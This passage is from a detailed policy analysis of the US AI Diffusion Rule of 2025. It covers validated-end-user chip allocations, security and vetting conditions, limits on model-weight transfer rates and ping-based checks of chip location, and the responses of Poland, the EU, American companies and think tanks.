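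BIS based the figures on the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models, and set the allocations about 12 months, or one generation, behind. The lag would have grown during 2027, when the allocation stayed flat. In absolute terms the clusters were still very large. At peak speed, 5,064 million TPP reaches the 10²⁶ operations of a controlled model in under four days:

5,064,000,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 316.5 million trillion operations per second

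10²⁶ ÷ (3.165 × 10²⁰) ≈ 316,000 seconds, or 3.7 days

A national VEU in India would thus have had the hardware to train a controlled model, but Supplement No. 10 prohibited VEUs from training such models outside the United States and the 18 allies without BIS's permission. They could fine-tune one, as long as this took no more than 25% of the operations of the original training, and they could rent out chips for running models. The allocation determined how far behind the frontier a company's cluster would be, but BIS relied on the company to comply with the training restriction.

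### A US cloud company with one million H100s

For universal VEUs, BIS set limits as shares of the company's total computing power instead of fixed quantities. The total included chips owned by parents and subsidiaries. At most 25% could be outside the United States and the 18 allies, and at most 7% in any single country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

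Suppose that a US cloud company owns one million H100s:

- At least 500,000 have to be in the United States.
- At most 250,000 can be in tier 2 countries.
- At most 70,000 can be in any one tier 2 country.

If the company uses its full tier 2 share of 250,000 chips, it must spread them across at least four countries, because three can hold only 210,000. With half its chips at home, the remaining 250,000 go to allies such as Germany or Japan. If it builds nothing in tier 2, it can place up to 500,000 in allied countries.

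Suppose it then wants 100,000 H100s in Malaysia. For these to be 7% of its total, it has to own about 1.43 million, so it must first add some 400,000 chips in other countries:

100,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1,430,000

Because BIS measured the shares in TPP, the company could also make room in Malaysia by replacing old chips in Virginia with faster ones.

Gibson Dunn found "no precedent within the EAR" for a requirement on where a company keeps its computing power. Export controls normally restrict what leaves the country, but this one also required companies to keep a share of their computing power at home. Harithas thought the numbers less striking than they appear, since, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the United States already had more than half of the world's AI data-center capacity, and together with the allies more than three quarters. That is a fair point about the industry as a whole,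 but it applies less to a single company whose next large sites were all in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, where the 7% limit would have applied first.

The percentages also produced some odd results. The company with one million H100s could have had 70,000 of them in the United Arab Emirates, while an Emirati company with national VEU approval could have had 80,000 there by the third quarter of 2025 and 320,000 in 2027. An American company with a universal approval would have needed almost 4.6 million H100s in total to be allowed 320,000 there. It could have applied for a national approval instead, but if it held both, the 7% limit would seem to apply to all its chips.

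The universal approval suited the largest cloud companies, most of which are American, but offered little to smaller allied companies. A German cloud provider with 20,000 H100s could install 1,400 of them in Poland, fewer than the roughly 1,700 it could import in one year under the low-volume exception without any approval. A national approval for Poland would have allowed it 40,000 or more.

### Ownership and Chinese equipment

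The ownership conditions covered the whole corporate group, including parents and subsidiaries. Under paragraph 13 of the supplement, BIS would check the group for ownership, control or influence from tier 3 countries, using the standards the US government applies to contractors with access to classified information. The group also could not have ties to military or military-intelligence users, including research agreements and joint activities.

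A VEU had to report investments and loans from tier 3 investors. If its shares traded mainly on an exchange in the United States or an allied country, it could leave out stakes below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower. For a company worth $50 billion, 1% would be $500 million, so the $1 million limit would apply. The VEU also had to tell the US government about joint ventures and other cooperation with tier 3 companies.

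BIS also required foreign companies to follow the US outbound investment rules, which restrict American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, AI and quantum technology. A Danish company with a universal approval would have had to follow these rules as if it were American when investing in a Shanghai start-up, and send any required notification to BIS. Denmark would have had no say, even though the investment would involve no American money or goods.

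VEUs then had to show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from tier 3 companies. The same applied to equipment and services on the Federal Communications Commission's list of security risks, which includes Huawei and ZTE. Harithas expected this to be especially difficult for tier 2 applicants, since many of their countries had built Chinese networking equipment into their infrastructure because it was cheaper, and replacing it would be complicated and expensive.

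BIS left unclear whether a company had to replace Chinese equipment throughout its business or only in its data centers. It asked applicants for a plan to keep such equipment out of "the data-center environment and supply chain", which suggests the latter. But the condition itself refers to the VEU's dependencies without mentioning data centers. Under the broader reading, a Malaysian telephone company that wanted to open an AI data center might have had to pay to replace much of its mobile network.

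### Buildings and networks

Paragraph 14 required data centers to meet a security baseline of FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's program for approving the cloud services it uses. They also had to meet nine additional controls from NIST 800-53, the US catalog of security measures on which FedRAMP is based. One of the nine requires tests in which hired intruders try to get into the building.

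An outside auditor had to certify compliance every year and make the certificate available to BIS. The auditor had to be recognized by FedRAMP and have already certified a cloud provider at the High level. A data center in Jakarta or Warsaw with a good record under international security standards would still have needed an auditor from this American system.

BIS prohibited windows in server rooms. It required the site to have either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. It also adopted three provisions from the Defense Department's building standard for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence.

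Other conditions left the method to the company. It had to install hardware and software to "detect and defeat tampering" with the chips, but BIS did not specify a technology or a test that the system had to pass. The company also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. Such procedures can do a good deal to stop thieves, but they will not stop a host government that decides to take the chips. BIS had a better chance of preventing that through an agreement with the government.

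The conditions also covered shipping and disposal. The company had to agree on a transport plan with the chip supplier, inspect each delivery and report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. It also had to wipe and dispose of chips at the end of their life in a way that others could verify.

### Limiting how fast model weights can leave

Paragraph 15 covered cybersecurity, including the protection of controlled model weights. The company had to store the weights on devices that no other organization used. It also had to review every interface through which someone could reach them, determine the data rate each interface needed for its normal purpose, and block faster transfers.

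This approach uses the difference in size between a model and its answers. Suppose that a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, so that the weights take up two trillion bytes. BIS set a stricter standard for any interface through which someone could extract the weights in six months or less. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds:

2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 15,800,000 ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

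That is slower than most home internet connections. If a chatbot sends each user 200 bytes of text per second, slightly more than 600 simultaneous users would reach it. Almost any commercial service would therefore have fallen under the stricter standard, which allowed access only through a narrow, well-defined programming interface, such as one that accepts a question and returns an answer. Most developers already served their closed models this way, so the condition mainly affected internal connections, such as those engineers use to copy files.

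A limit on data transfer speed does not stop someone from carrying out the storage devices, so BIS combined it with the conditions on buildings and staff. BIS also required the company to secure the interface against extraction attacks, in which an outsider reconstructs a model from many of its answers.

Most tier 2 companies would not have had controlled model weights to protect. Under paragraph 8, a VEU could store these weights outside the United States and the 18 allies only in facilities owned or operated by American or allied companies. An Indian national VEU that met every security standard in the supplement still could not have kept a controlled American model in its own data center in Mumbai.

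### Vetting staff

The company had to plan a vetting process for everyone with access to the data center or its systems. For unescorted access, it had to check people against US sanctions lists and exclude anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service of a tier 3 country, or for a company on the Entity List. People who had worked for other companies from tier 3 countries needed additional vetting of their continuing ties.

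BIS based these checks on employment history and did not mention nationality, but the wording was still broad. It would have excluded an engineer who had spent a year at Huawei, which is on the Entity List, and also a nurse from a Chinese public hospital who later retrained as a technician. Because Cyprus was in tier 3, the wording also covered former Cypriot civil servants, so an operator in Athens that applied it literally would have had to escort a former clerk of the Cypriot tax office in its server rooms.

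### Counting chips and inspecting data centers

Each VEU had to report twice a year how many controlled chips its whole group had bought, moved and installed, facility by facility, and how many it had lost, scrapped or resold. It had to keep records for five years and let BIS audit both the records and the data centers. If it broke a condition, BIS could revoke its approval for one country or worldwide and refuse it further licenses.

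The reporting deadlines were carelessly drafted. Paragraph 10 required reports by February 1 and August 1, while the main VEU regulation required a similar inventory report by January 15 and July 15. National VEUs had to add a list of their current customers to the latter. BIS may have intended two separate reports, but it did not explain why a company should count the same chips twice within about two weeks.

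The description of which data centers to count has a larger problem. BIS asked for chips installed in all destinations except tier 3 and "countries not listed" among the United States and the 18 allies. Taken literally, this covers only data centers in the United States and allied countries, and leaves out all of tier 2, where BIS had the most reason to want a count. This was probably a mistake. The same paragraph of the rule also required a breakdown of the group's computing power everywhere outside tier 3, which would have given BIS at least the totals for tier 2.

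### Checking where the chips are

Applicants for national approval also had to describe how they could verify that chips had not left the approved country. BIS gave the example of "ping times to nearby secure servers". Universal VEUs did not have to do this, although they could hold chips in dozens of countries.

A ping is a short message that asks a computer to reply, and the ping time is the delay until the reply arrives. No signal can travel faster than light, and in optical fiber signals travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second. Since the message has to go out and back, each millisecond of delay allows for a distance of at most 100 kilometers:

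maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × delay ÷ 2

If a trusted server in Abu Dhabi sends a message to a chip and gets an answer within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometers away. An answer from Shanghai, about 6,500 kilometers away, would take at least 65 milliseconds. With several servers in different cities, the operator can narrow the area down further.

A quick response shows that a chip is nearby, but busy networks and indirect cables add delay, so a chip in the right building can still look distant. The operator needs a server near the data center that BIS has reason to trust.

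The check also has to identify which chip replied. Any computer in the building can reply to an ordinary ping, even after the chips are gone. A stronger version gives each chip a secret key. The server sends a random number, and the chip signs it with the key, producing a signature that no other chip can. If someone has moved the chip to Shanghai, a computer in Abu Dhabi could forward the number to it, but the signature would come back too late. BIS mentioned only ping times and did not ask for keys.

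Even a good version of this check cannot distinguish a chip that is switched off or in a crate from one with a broken cable. It also cannot always determine which side of a border a chip is on. Brest, in the tier 3 country of Belarus, is less than 200 kilometers from Warsaw, so a response to a Warsaw server after 2 milliseconds could come from either side of the border. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip, because the ping time would be the same if a Chinese company were renting it over the internet.

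BIS put the duty to verify location in Supplement No. 8, the list of information for applications, rather than among the continuing conditions in Supplement No. 10. It asked for "an overview of the applicant's ability" to verify location but set no minimum accuracy or testing schedule. An applicant could have described a reasonable system and then rarely used it, unless BIS made regular checks a condition of that approval.

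### What applied to allied companies at home

An allied company that only bought chips for its own data center at home did not have to meet any condition in Supplement No. 10. Its data center could have windows and use Chinese network equipment, for example. The conditions applied when the company received controlled model weights under the allies' exemption or sought VEU approval.

| What the allied company did | Conditions from Supplement No. 10 | Due |
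|---|---|---|
| Used chips in its own data center at home | None | – |
| Received controlled model weights and stored them at home | Paragraphs 14, 15 and 18: buildings and networks, cybersecurity, staff vetting | January 15, 2026 |
| Built in tier 2 under a universal approval | All conditions for universal VEUs | May 15, 2025, but January 15, 2026 for paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 |

BIS regulated allied data centers most directly through the conditions in the second row. A French company that wanted to keep a controlled American model in Lyon needed FedRAMP High security, an auditor from the American system, a windowless server room and American rules on whom it could let in. An American company storing the same model in Virginia needed none of these measures under the rule, because moving weights within the United States is not an export. A French company that trained its own model and kept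 it in place didn't need them either, because nobody had transferred the weights to it.

A universal approval also affected a company's operations in its home country, because many of the conditions covered the whole corporate group. If the French company applied to build in Morocco, BIS would examine the Paris parent's owners, investors and military ties, and count the chips in Lyon when calculating the shares. The data center in Lyon would probably not have to meet FedRAMP High, because a VEU approval covers specific sites and the chips in Lyon would have arrived under the allies' exemption. But this is unclear, because paragraph 14 refers to "the VEU's datacenters", which could mean all of them.

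The delay to January 2026 covered most of the ordinary security requirements, including those in paragraph 14 for FedRAMP High, an outside audit, guards, building standards and tamper detection. Applicants had to promise to comply by the deadline, but a national VEU could have installed up to 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, before any of these requirements applied. Until then, BIS would have relied on its review of the application and on the conditions for ownership, equipment and shipping. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows that the supplement was still in the regulations in August 2026, although BIS had long said that it would not enforce the rule.

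### Did a national VEU need its government's agreement?

The regulation is inconsistent about whether a national VEU approval requires an arrangement between the United States and the host government. In the main text on VEUs, in AGORA's copy, assurances between the two governments "may be sought" before BIS grants the approval. In paragraph 12 of Supplement No. 10, a tier 2 company is eligible only "if there is a government-to-government arrangement" with the United States. Harithas instead writes that BIS strongly encouraged applicants to secure an assurance first.

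The two passages also refer to different governments. The main text refers to the government of the country where the company wants to build, while paragraph 12 refers to the company's own government. This makes no difference for an Indian company building in India. For a Swiss company building in India, the Indian government would have to give the assurances under the main text, and the Swiss government would need an arrangement under paragraph 12.

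If paragraph 12 applied as written, a company could meet every security condition and still be denied approval because its government had no agreement with the United States. An approved company could also lose its national approval later, because BIS could revoke it if either government ended the agreement. An American company with a universal approval could lose its right to operate in that country for the same reason.

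BIS did not define the arrangement or say whether it was the same as the assurances that could double a country's cap. A Polish company preparing an application in early 2025 could have applied to BIS directly under the looser reading, but would have needed to ask Poland's foreign ministry to open talks with the United States under the stricter one.

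## January to May 2025: how allied governments responded

Ten of the EU's 27 members were among the 18 exempt allies when the US announced the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025. Sixteen others were in tier 2 and subject to its cap, and Cyprus was in tier 3. The English-language news site Notes from Poland (2025) incorrectly put all 17 in tier 2.

The European Commission, which conducts trade policy for the EU, objected the same day, as Agence Europe's *European Commission concerned about restrictions announced by Joe Biden* (2025) reported. In the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the commissioners for technology and trade expressed concern about restrictions on "selected EU Member States and their companies". They argued that selling chips to the EU without limits was in America's economic and security interest, and called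 the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". They threatened no countermeasures. A week before Donald Trump took office, they looked forward to "engaging constructively with the next US administration".

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania issued their own statement, which the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. They warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and damage to their national AI industries, and offered to work with the European Commission and the US. They objected to their exclusion from the list of exempt allies in paragraph (a) of Supplement No. 5, but did not ask for a higher cap.

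The ten exempt members had less reason to protest, since a complaint could not improve their access to chips. But BIS could remove a country from the list by amending the supplement. Holger Hoos, a founder of a European network of AI laboratories, told Science|Business (*European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions*, 2025) that people in Germany, his home country, "should be worried" about the next administration extending the restrictions.

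### The single-market objection

Goods move between EU countries without customs checks, and EU law largely prohibits members from restricting exports to one another. Davies (2025), in *What impact will the US' new AI chip export restrictions have*, gives the example of a buyer in Germany who wants to take chips to Austria, and asks whether the importer would have to apply for a license in Austria.

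Under the rule, a German company would have needed a license from BIS in Washington to send controlled chips to Austria, because US law treated the shipment as a reexport. If BIS approved, the chips would have counted against Austria's allocation. Neither the German nor the Austrian government would have had any say in the decision. No customs officer would have checked the shipment.

The headquarters test also affected chips that never crossed a border. EU law lets a company from one member state set up in another on the same terms as local companies. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, two neighboring data centers in Munich could have faced different limits if one had a parent company in Stuttgart and the other in Vienna. The Commission's complaint covered this by mentioning the member states' companies as well as the states themselves.

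The test also gave companies a reason to move. An Estonian start-up that moved its headquarters and parent company to Berlin could have bought chips in Germany without a cap, though it would still have needed a license to install a large number of them in Tallinn. For a government trying to build a national AI industry, losing the company could have been worse than waiting for a license.

The European Parliament debated the rule on February 11. According to the Parliament's briefing for the debate, *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), members had put a question to the Commission but did not plan a resolution. Borys Budka, a Polish member, presented the question for the industry committee. According to a translation of his speech on the website of the German party Partei des Fortschritts, he argued that sorting member states into categories undermined the EU's common commercial policy,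 under which they trade with the rest of the world as a bloc.

Budka then asked how the Commission would protect the countries under a cap, and how the rule affected plans for AI factories, which are supercomputing centers open to companies and researchers. He also asked what the Commission was doing to speed up AI chip production in Europe, and whether it would revise the Chips Act, the EU's 2023 law to support its chip industry. Most of his questions were about what the EU could do for itself, and he did not ask what the Commission would offer Washington in return for an exemption.

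The single-market objection is fairly weak as a legal argument. EU law does not bind the United States. The EU has a common regulation on exports of sensitive goods, but national authorities enforce it and issue the licenses. BIS had said it was judging whether governments had taken measures against diversion, so it had some reason to look at each country separately.

The practical argument is much stronger. If BIS did not trust Bulgaria to stop chips from leaving for Russia or China, exempting Germany left a gap, because anyone could drive chips from Germany to Bulgaria without passing a customs post. To prevent this, BIS relied on the German buyer's signed promise, which a smuggler would have ignored. Honest companies that kept the promise would have lost some business in other EU countries.

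Switzerland and Israel were under the same cap as Austria, but the European Commission had objected only on behalf of EU members, so the Swiss and Israeli governments had to make their own cases in Washington.

### Shared supercomputers

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking buys supercomputers with money from the EU and its members, and researchers from many countries use them. Science|Business counted nine machines so far, five of them in countries under a cap: Luxembourg, Czechia, Bulgaria, Slovenia and Portugal. Three more were planned in Greece, Poland and Hungary. Greece and Luxembourg were also due to host two of the first AI factories.

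Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Science|Business only that the rule "may potentially have an impact" on these machines. The Commission would consult member states and industry, then send its comments to the US government.

His caution was justified because the immediate effect would have been small. The rule did not affect chips already installed. A new machine with up to about 1,700 H100s could have avoided a license, and one with 5,000 would have used a tenth of the host country's cap. Polish researchers could have kept using machines in Finland or Spain for any work short of training a model with 10²⁶ operations.

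Upgrades were a more serious problem. Hoos pointed out that an AI factory built in early 2025 would be out of date within three years. It would need new chips in 2028, but BIS had published no allocations beyond 2027. Luxembourg could have agreed to host a machine for the whole EU without knowing whether it would be able to upgrade the machine. The machine would also have used up Luxembourg's own allocation, even if it mainly served French and German scientists.

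The headquarters test might even have affected machines in exempt countries, because the Joint Undertaking has its seat in Luxembourg. If BIS had treated the Joint Undertaking as the buyer of a supercomputer in Germany or Spain, the purchase would have failed the test on a literal reading. BIS is unlikely to have intended this, and it could have solved the problem with a license. The test was designed for corporate groups and was a poor fit for a body that 27 governments had set up to buy computers together.

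### Poland's protest

Poland was preparing a large AI program when the US announced the rule. Days earlier, according to Notes from Poland, digital affairs minister Krzysztof Gawkowski had told parliament that the country would become a European leader in building AI factories. PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025) reported that on January 15 he called the US decision "incomprehensible" and asked the foreign minister to take urgent action. He said all EU countries should be treated the same, and that the decision showed Washington did not understand that it had a loyal ally.

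President Andrzej Duda complained that Poland had ended up in "the second basket", among countries that the United States did not consider its most trusted friends. Ian Murphy and Marceli Hązła quote his remark in translation in *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), and note that Poland had recently signed larger arms contracts with the United States than any other ally. Poland had good reason to ask why it could not buy unlimited computer chips when the United States trusted it with advanced weapons.

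Polish Radio's *U.S. AI chip export curbs place Poland in 'second tier'* (2025) noted in its headline that Mongolia and Nigeria were in the same tier. It also mistakenly described the cap of 50,000 chips as annual, when it covered three years.

### How much the cap would have cost Poland

Gawkowski's deputy, Dariusz Standerski, was calmer. He told Polish radio that the country was using less than 10% of its new limit and that the cap would not halt AI development in Poland in 2025 or 2026, though he still called the cap a long-term problem.

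Ten percent of the cap is about 5,000 H100s. If Standerski meant the chips Poland already had, none of them counted toward the cap, because BIS started its tally in 2025. If he meant annual purchases at a constant rate, Poland would have used at most 15,000 of its 50,000 by the end of 2027.

Demand for AI chips was not constant, however. Suppose that Poland licensed 5,000 H100s in 2025 and that its purchases then grew by a factor *g* each year. It would reach the cap at the end of 2027 if:

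5,000 × (1 + *g* + *g*²) = 50,000

*g* ≈ 2.5

If Poland's purchases had doubled every year, it would have licensed 35,000 H100s and stayed under the cap. If they had tripled, it would have needed 65,000 and run out during 2027. Such growth was possible for a country starting from a low base, and newer chips would have used up the allocation faster. Small orders and chips for approved data-center companies did not count toward the cap, so Poland had more room than under the formula alone.

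The government's budget supports the same conclusion. Brussels Signal's *Not such close allies* reported that Poland's AI fund would receive €1 billion from EU funds. At an assumed €30,000 per chip, that would buy about 33,000 H100s if the government spent all of it on chips and none on buildings or electricity. The newspaper Gazeta Wyborcza noted at the time that not all of the money was for AI.

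The cap was small only compared with what the largest American companies were buying. Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, in 2024, according to Davies. Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, concluded that tier 2 countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence". His conclusion was blunt but fair, since BIS deliberately set even approved companies' allocations about a year behind the frontier. But Poland had no project on that scale that the rule would have stopped.

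Antonia Hmaidi, an analyst at the think tank Merics, made a similar point to Davies about Portugal. She said the country would not be buying chips for big data centers yet but might be in five years. She thought it shortsighted to sort countries by how advanced their AI industries were at the time.

Uncertainty was probably the largest material harm before 2028. Standerski complained that the limits ran only to 2027 and that a new administration might arrange the world "completely differently", which made it hard to plan public purchases. A ministry tendering for a data center has to know whether the winning bidder can get chips in the third and fourth years. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, warned that the restrictions could endanger Poland's digital strategy, which runs to 2035. It also predicted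 that they would discourage large companies from tier 1 countries from building data centers in Poland. But an American cloud company with a universal approval and one million H100s could have put more chips in Poland than the national cap allowed.

For the three years that the caps covered, the harm to Poland was mostly to its status, but it was not trivial. A company choosing between Warsaw and Berlin for a new data center would have noticed that the US government had listed Germany as trusted but not Poland, even if the company needed only a few thousand chips.

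### Whether Washington consulted anyone beforehand

The Polish evidence is the clearest. The digital affairs ministry told PAP that the matter had "never been the subject of any consultations" with it, and Gawkowski said the US had not informed Poland of the decision. The Polish embassy in Washington had to ask for an explanation afterwards. In March, Standerski said the outgoing administration could not give a specific reason for putting Poland in tier 2, Reuters reported.

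The Commission had some contact with Washington before it published its statement, since Virkkunen and Šefčovič wrote that they had "already shared" their concerns with the Biden administration. But BIS may not have asked for their views. The Commission could have been reacting to a leak, because reports of country limits were circulating by January 12, when an American commentator criticized them in a post that Notes from Poland reproduces.

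If there was a consultation, it did not cover the choice of countries. On February 19, members of the Parliament's trade committee asked Leopoldo Rubinacci, a senior Commission trade official, why the US had treated member states differently. "The United States has simply not given us an explanation for their choice," he replied, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission's strategy*. Some members were annoyed that he did not know more. Five weeks after the announcement, the Commission knew only the two general criteria that BIS had published.

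These statements show that BIS put at least one close ally under a cap without asking its digital ministry about safeguards against diversion, although such safeguards were one of the criteria. The Brussels think tank CERRE's paper *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) describes this as part of a longer pattern, and finds that coordination with Europe on AI and national security was limited even under President Biden. The statements do not show whether US officials spoke privately with any of the 18 exempt governments.

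### Talks with two administrations

On January 15, five days before the Biden administration left office, Polish deputy foreign minister Jakub Wiśniewski spoke with the US ambassador, Mark Brzezinski. The Polish foreign ministry said afterwards that the US had committed to consultations at political and technical levels.

Poland then took its case to the Trump administration. Gawkowski raised the limits with Vice President JD Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February. By March, Standerski was calling the dialogue "very constructive" and saw "a big chance" that Poland would move to tier 1.

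He also said that consultations would last until May 15, the deadline for public comments to BIS on the rule. Polish Radio's earlier report *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025) described the US government as reviewing feedback from Poland, other countries and private companies until that date. Part of what Polish officials called talks, though certainly not the conversation with Vance, may therefore have been the ordinary comment period, in which a foreign government has no more standing than a trade association.

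Poland asked to join the list of allies, but BIS had provided for a different request, in which a government gave assurances about chip security and got its cap doubled. Fortune (2025) wrote that Poland and the Baltic states could raise their caps only by negotiating with Washington, but a country that used under a tenth of its cap had little use for another 50,000 chips. Tier 1 status would have removed the cap, the headquarters problem and the insult of being left off the list. There was no formal way to apply for it, so Poland had to rely on political contacts. Neither Polish ministers nor the Commission described offering the assurances that the rule invited.

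The Commission made less progress than Poland. Rubinacci told the trade committee that it was trying to negotiate a solution before the restrictions applied in mid-May. But the negotiations were on hold because US officials were waiting for a decision on AI policy within their own government.

Since BIS had not defined the assurances, European governments also could not tell what the new administration might ask for. Matthew Eitel of the think tank CEPA told Davies that Trump could refuse to raise a country's cap unless it met NATO spending commitments or sent peacekeepers to Ukraine. Hmaidi doubted that he could use the chip rules this way, because officials concerned with national security would resist trading them away. She added that tariffs would be easier to use. By April, Reuters was reporting that Trump saw chip policy as leverage in trade negotiations, according to Polish Radio's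 Washington correspondent, Marek Wałkuski. That was closer to Eitel's view, and Digital Watch's *EU Parliament challenges US-EU Trade deal while rallying around digital autonomy* notes that the EU later promised to buy $40 billion worth of American AI chips as part of a trade deal.

The US announced in May that it would withdraw the rule. None of the capped EU countries had joined the list by then. Gawkowski welcomed the decision and said Polish representatives had been "actively advocating for this change in recent months". Other Polish politicians credited a recent meeting between Trump and Karol Nawrocki, then a presidential candidate, but Wałkuski dismissed that explanation. Allied complaints probably contributed to the withdrawal, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the American chip and cloud companies, which were asking for much the same thing.

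## January to May 2025: the arguments of companies and analysts

American companies began criticizing the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS published it. The technology industry group CCIA (2025) says that it and four other trade associations wrote to the Biden administration in December 2024 about the rule's reported contents and the administration's haste. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the cloud company Oracle, predicted in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024) that the United States would "cede most of the world's advanced AI implementations to China".

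The rule had fewer defenders outside government. The most prominent were Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, and researchers at think tanks such as RAND.

### Chips reaching China through third countries

RAND researcher Lennart Heim published a paper on the rule the day after it was announced. The paper's opening, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*, describes computing power as a "strategic leverage point" for shaping how AI spreads. Heim gave his reasons at greater length in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a group interview that also included Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis.

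Goodrich described reports of a data center built as a scam, whose operators packed everything up and shipped it out after Nvidia had inspected the chips once. But when another guest, the *Chip War* author Chris Miller, asked what share of the chips sold to tier 2 countries went to China, Goodrich replied that no one really knew, because only the suppliers could see the sales figures. That is a good argument for a license requirement that would show BIS where chips were going, but a weaker one for any particular cap.

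Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives numbers for two smuggling cases, including one in which a South Korean company sent 53,000 banned American chips worth $12 million to China. Those chips averaged about $226 each, while an AI data-center chip cost around $30,000, so they were probably not the kind the rule covered. South Korea was also in tier 1, where the caps did not apply.

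In the other, more relevant case, prosecutors in Singapore, a tier 2 country, were pursuing an alleged $390 million scheme that, according to Anthropic, sent servers with Nvidia chips to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. At $30,000 per chip, $390 million would buy at most 13,000 H100s, about a quarter of Singapore's cap, so the cap alone would not have stopped the scheme. A license application might have exposed it.

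Smugglers could also have avoided applying for a license by using shell companies. Eight shell companies with no visible connection, each buying 1,700 H100s under the low-volume exception, could have imported more than 13,000 in one year. Anthropic therefore asked BIS to lower the limit. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), also called the exception a loophole and noted that Huawei had already used a network of shell companies to get other chips and chipmaking tools.

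The rule also left a gap for renting chips. Heim acknowledged that it did not deal with Chinese companies using chips abroad over the internet, and Patel said that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, was a top customer of Oracle and Google. Patel and colleagues thought BIS had left this gap deliberately, to keep Chinese companies dependent on American clouds that Washington could later cut off. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* was more optimistic, finding that the rule and a companion rule for chip factories closed most of the routes Chinese companies had used.

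### Where the largest clusters would be

Supporters also wanted the largest data centers to stay in the United States and allied countries. Goodrich compared them to chip factories, which other governments had lured away with subsidies. Anthropic put the US share of chip production at 40% in 1990 and 12% in 2025. It warned that within three to five years the United States could depend on foreign data centers for its own AI use, and argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce to build data centers at full speed both at home and abroad.

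Critics could answer that companies were already building mostly in the United States. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis published on the day of the announcement called parts of the rule less dramatic than they looked, because most of the world's AI computing capacity was in the United States. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* said the company would spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States.

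The disagreement was about the following years. Patel and colleagues reported that shortages of power and electrical equipment were slowing American construction, and that foreign developers were offering huge sites instead, including a planned 4,750-megawatt campus in Brazil. Anthropic saw such offers as the danger. But Patel told ChinaTalk that data centers in the West did not have room for all the chips, so sales elsewhere would not fully replace those lost in tier 2.

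Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips. Harithas calculated that Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably have exceeded the 7% limit for one country. Anthropic needs large amounts of computing power and would have gained if more of a scarce supply had stayed with American developers.

### Using access to chips as leverage

The third argument for the rule was that countries and companies wanted American chips badly enough to accept conditions. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thought the validated end user program gave tier 2 companies a reason to separate from Chinese suppliers. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*, described the policy as a way to build "a trusted technology ecosystem around the world".

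Anthropic wanted the United States to use this leverage more. It proposed letting countries with good data-center security and export controls move up a tier, possibly by signing anti-smuggling agreements with the United States. Countries with a high risk of smuggling would have to sign one before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. The agreement would require them to align their export controls with those of the United States, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

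Unlike the rule, this would have given a government like Poland's a way to earn tier 1 status. It would also have made the conditions for some other countries much stricter.

Anthropic opposed pausing the rule while officials revised it, arguing that Chinese buyers would use the time to stockpile chips. There was a precedent for this, as China's imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands nearly doubled in the first eight months of 2023, just before Dutch licensing began.

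### The caps

The critics differed on how much of the rule to keep. Nvidia rejected the whole rule as "misguided" and said it would do nothing for US security. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, asked for "a significant rethink" in its April comment. Oracle wanted BIS to withdraw the rule and start again with a proposal open to comment. Microsoft wanted to remove some parts and strengthen others.

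| | Caps and location limits | Choice of countries | Security conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Remove the caps | Take allies out of tier 2 | Keep and strengthen |
| Oracle | Withdraw | Tier 1 far too small | Objected to FedRAMP High |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Would distort the market | Use BIS's existing country groups | Objected to compliance costs generally |
| Anthropic | Keep, with a lower limit for small orders | Let countries move up | Keep, and add government agreements |

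The caps drew the most resistance. Microsoft said customers in tier 2 countries had begun to doubt whether they could buy enough computing power in the future, which hurts a cloud company well before any cap is reached.

The effect would have varied a great deal between countries. Poland was using less than a tenth of its cap, but Malaysia's plans were far larger than its own. Harithas reported that Malaysian data-center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of it designed for advanced Nvidia chips. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, half of that capacity would power:

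1,750,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 1.25 million H100s

That is 25 times the national cap. For tier 2 as a whole, Patel and colleagues expected AI chips to account for more than 5,000 megawatts by 2027, or about 3.6 million H100s on the same assumption. They did not think all of this was at risk, because American cloud companies could build part of it under universal approvals.

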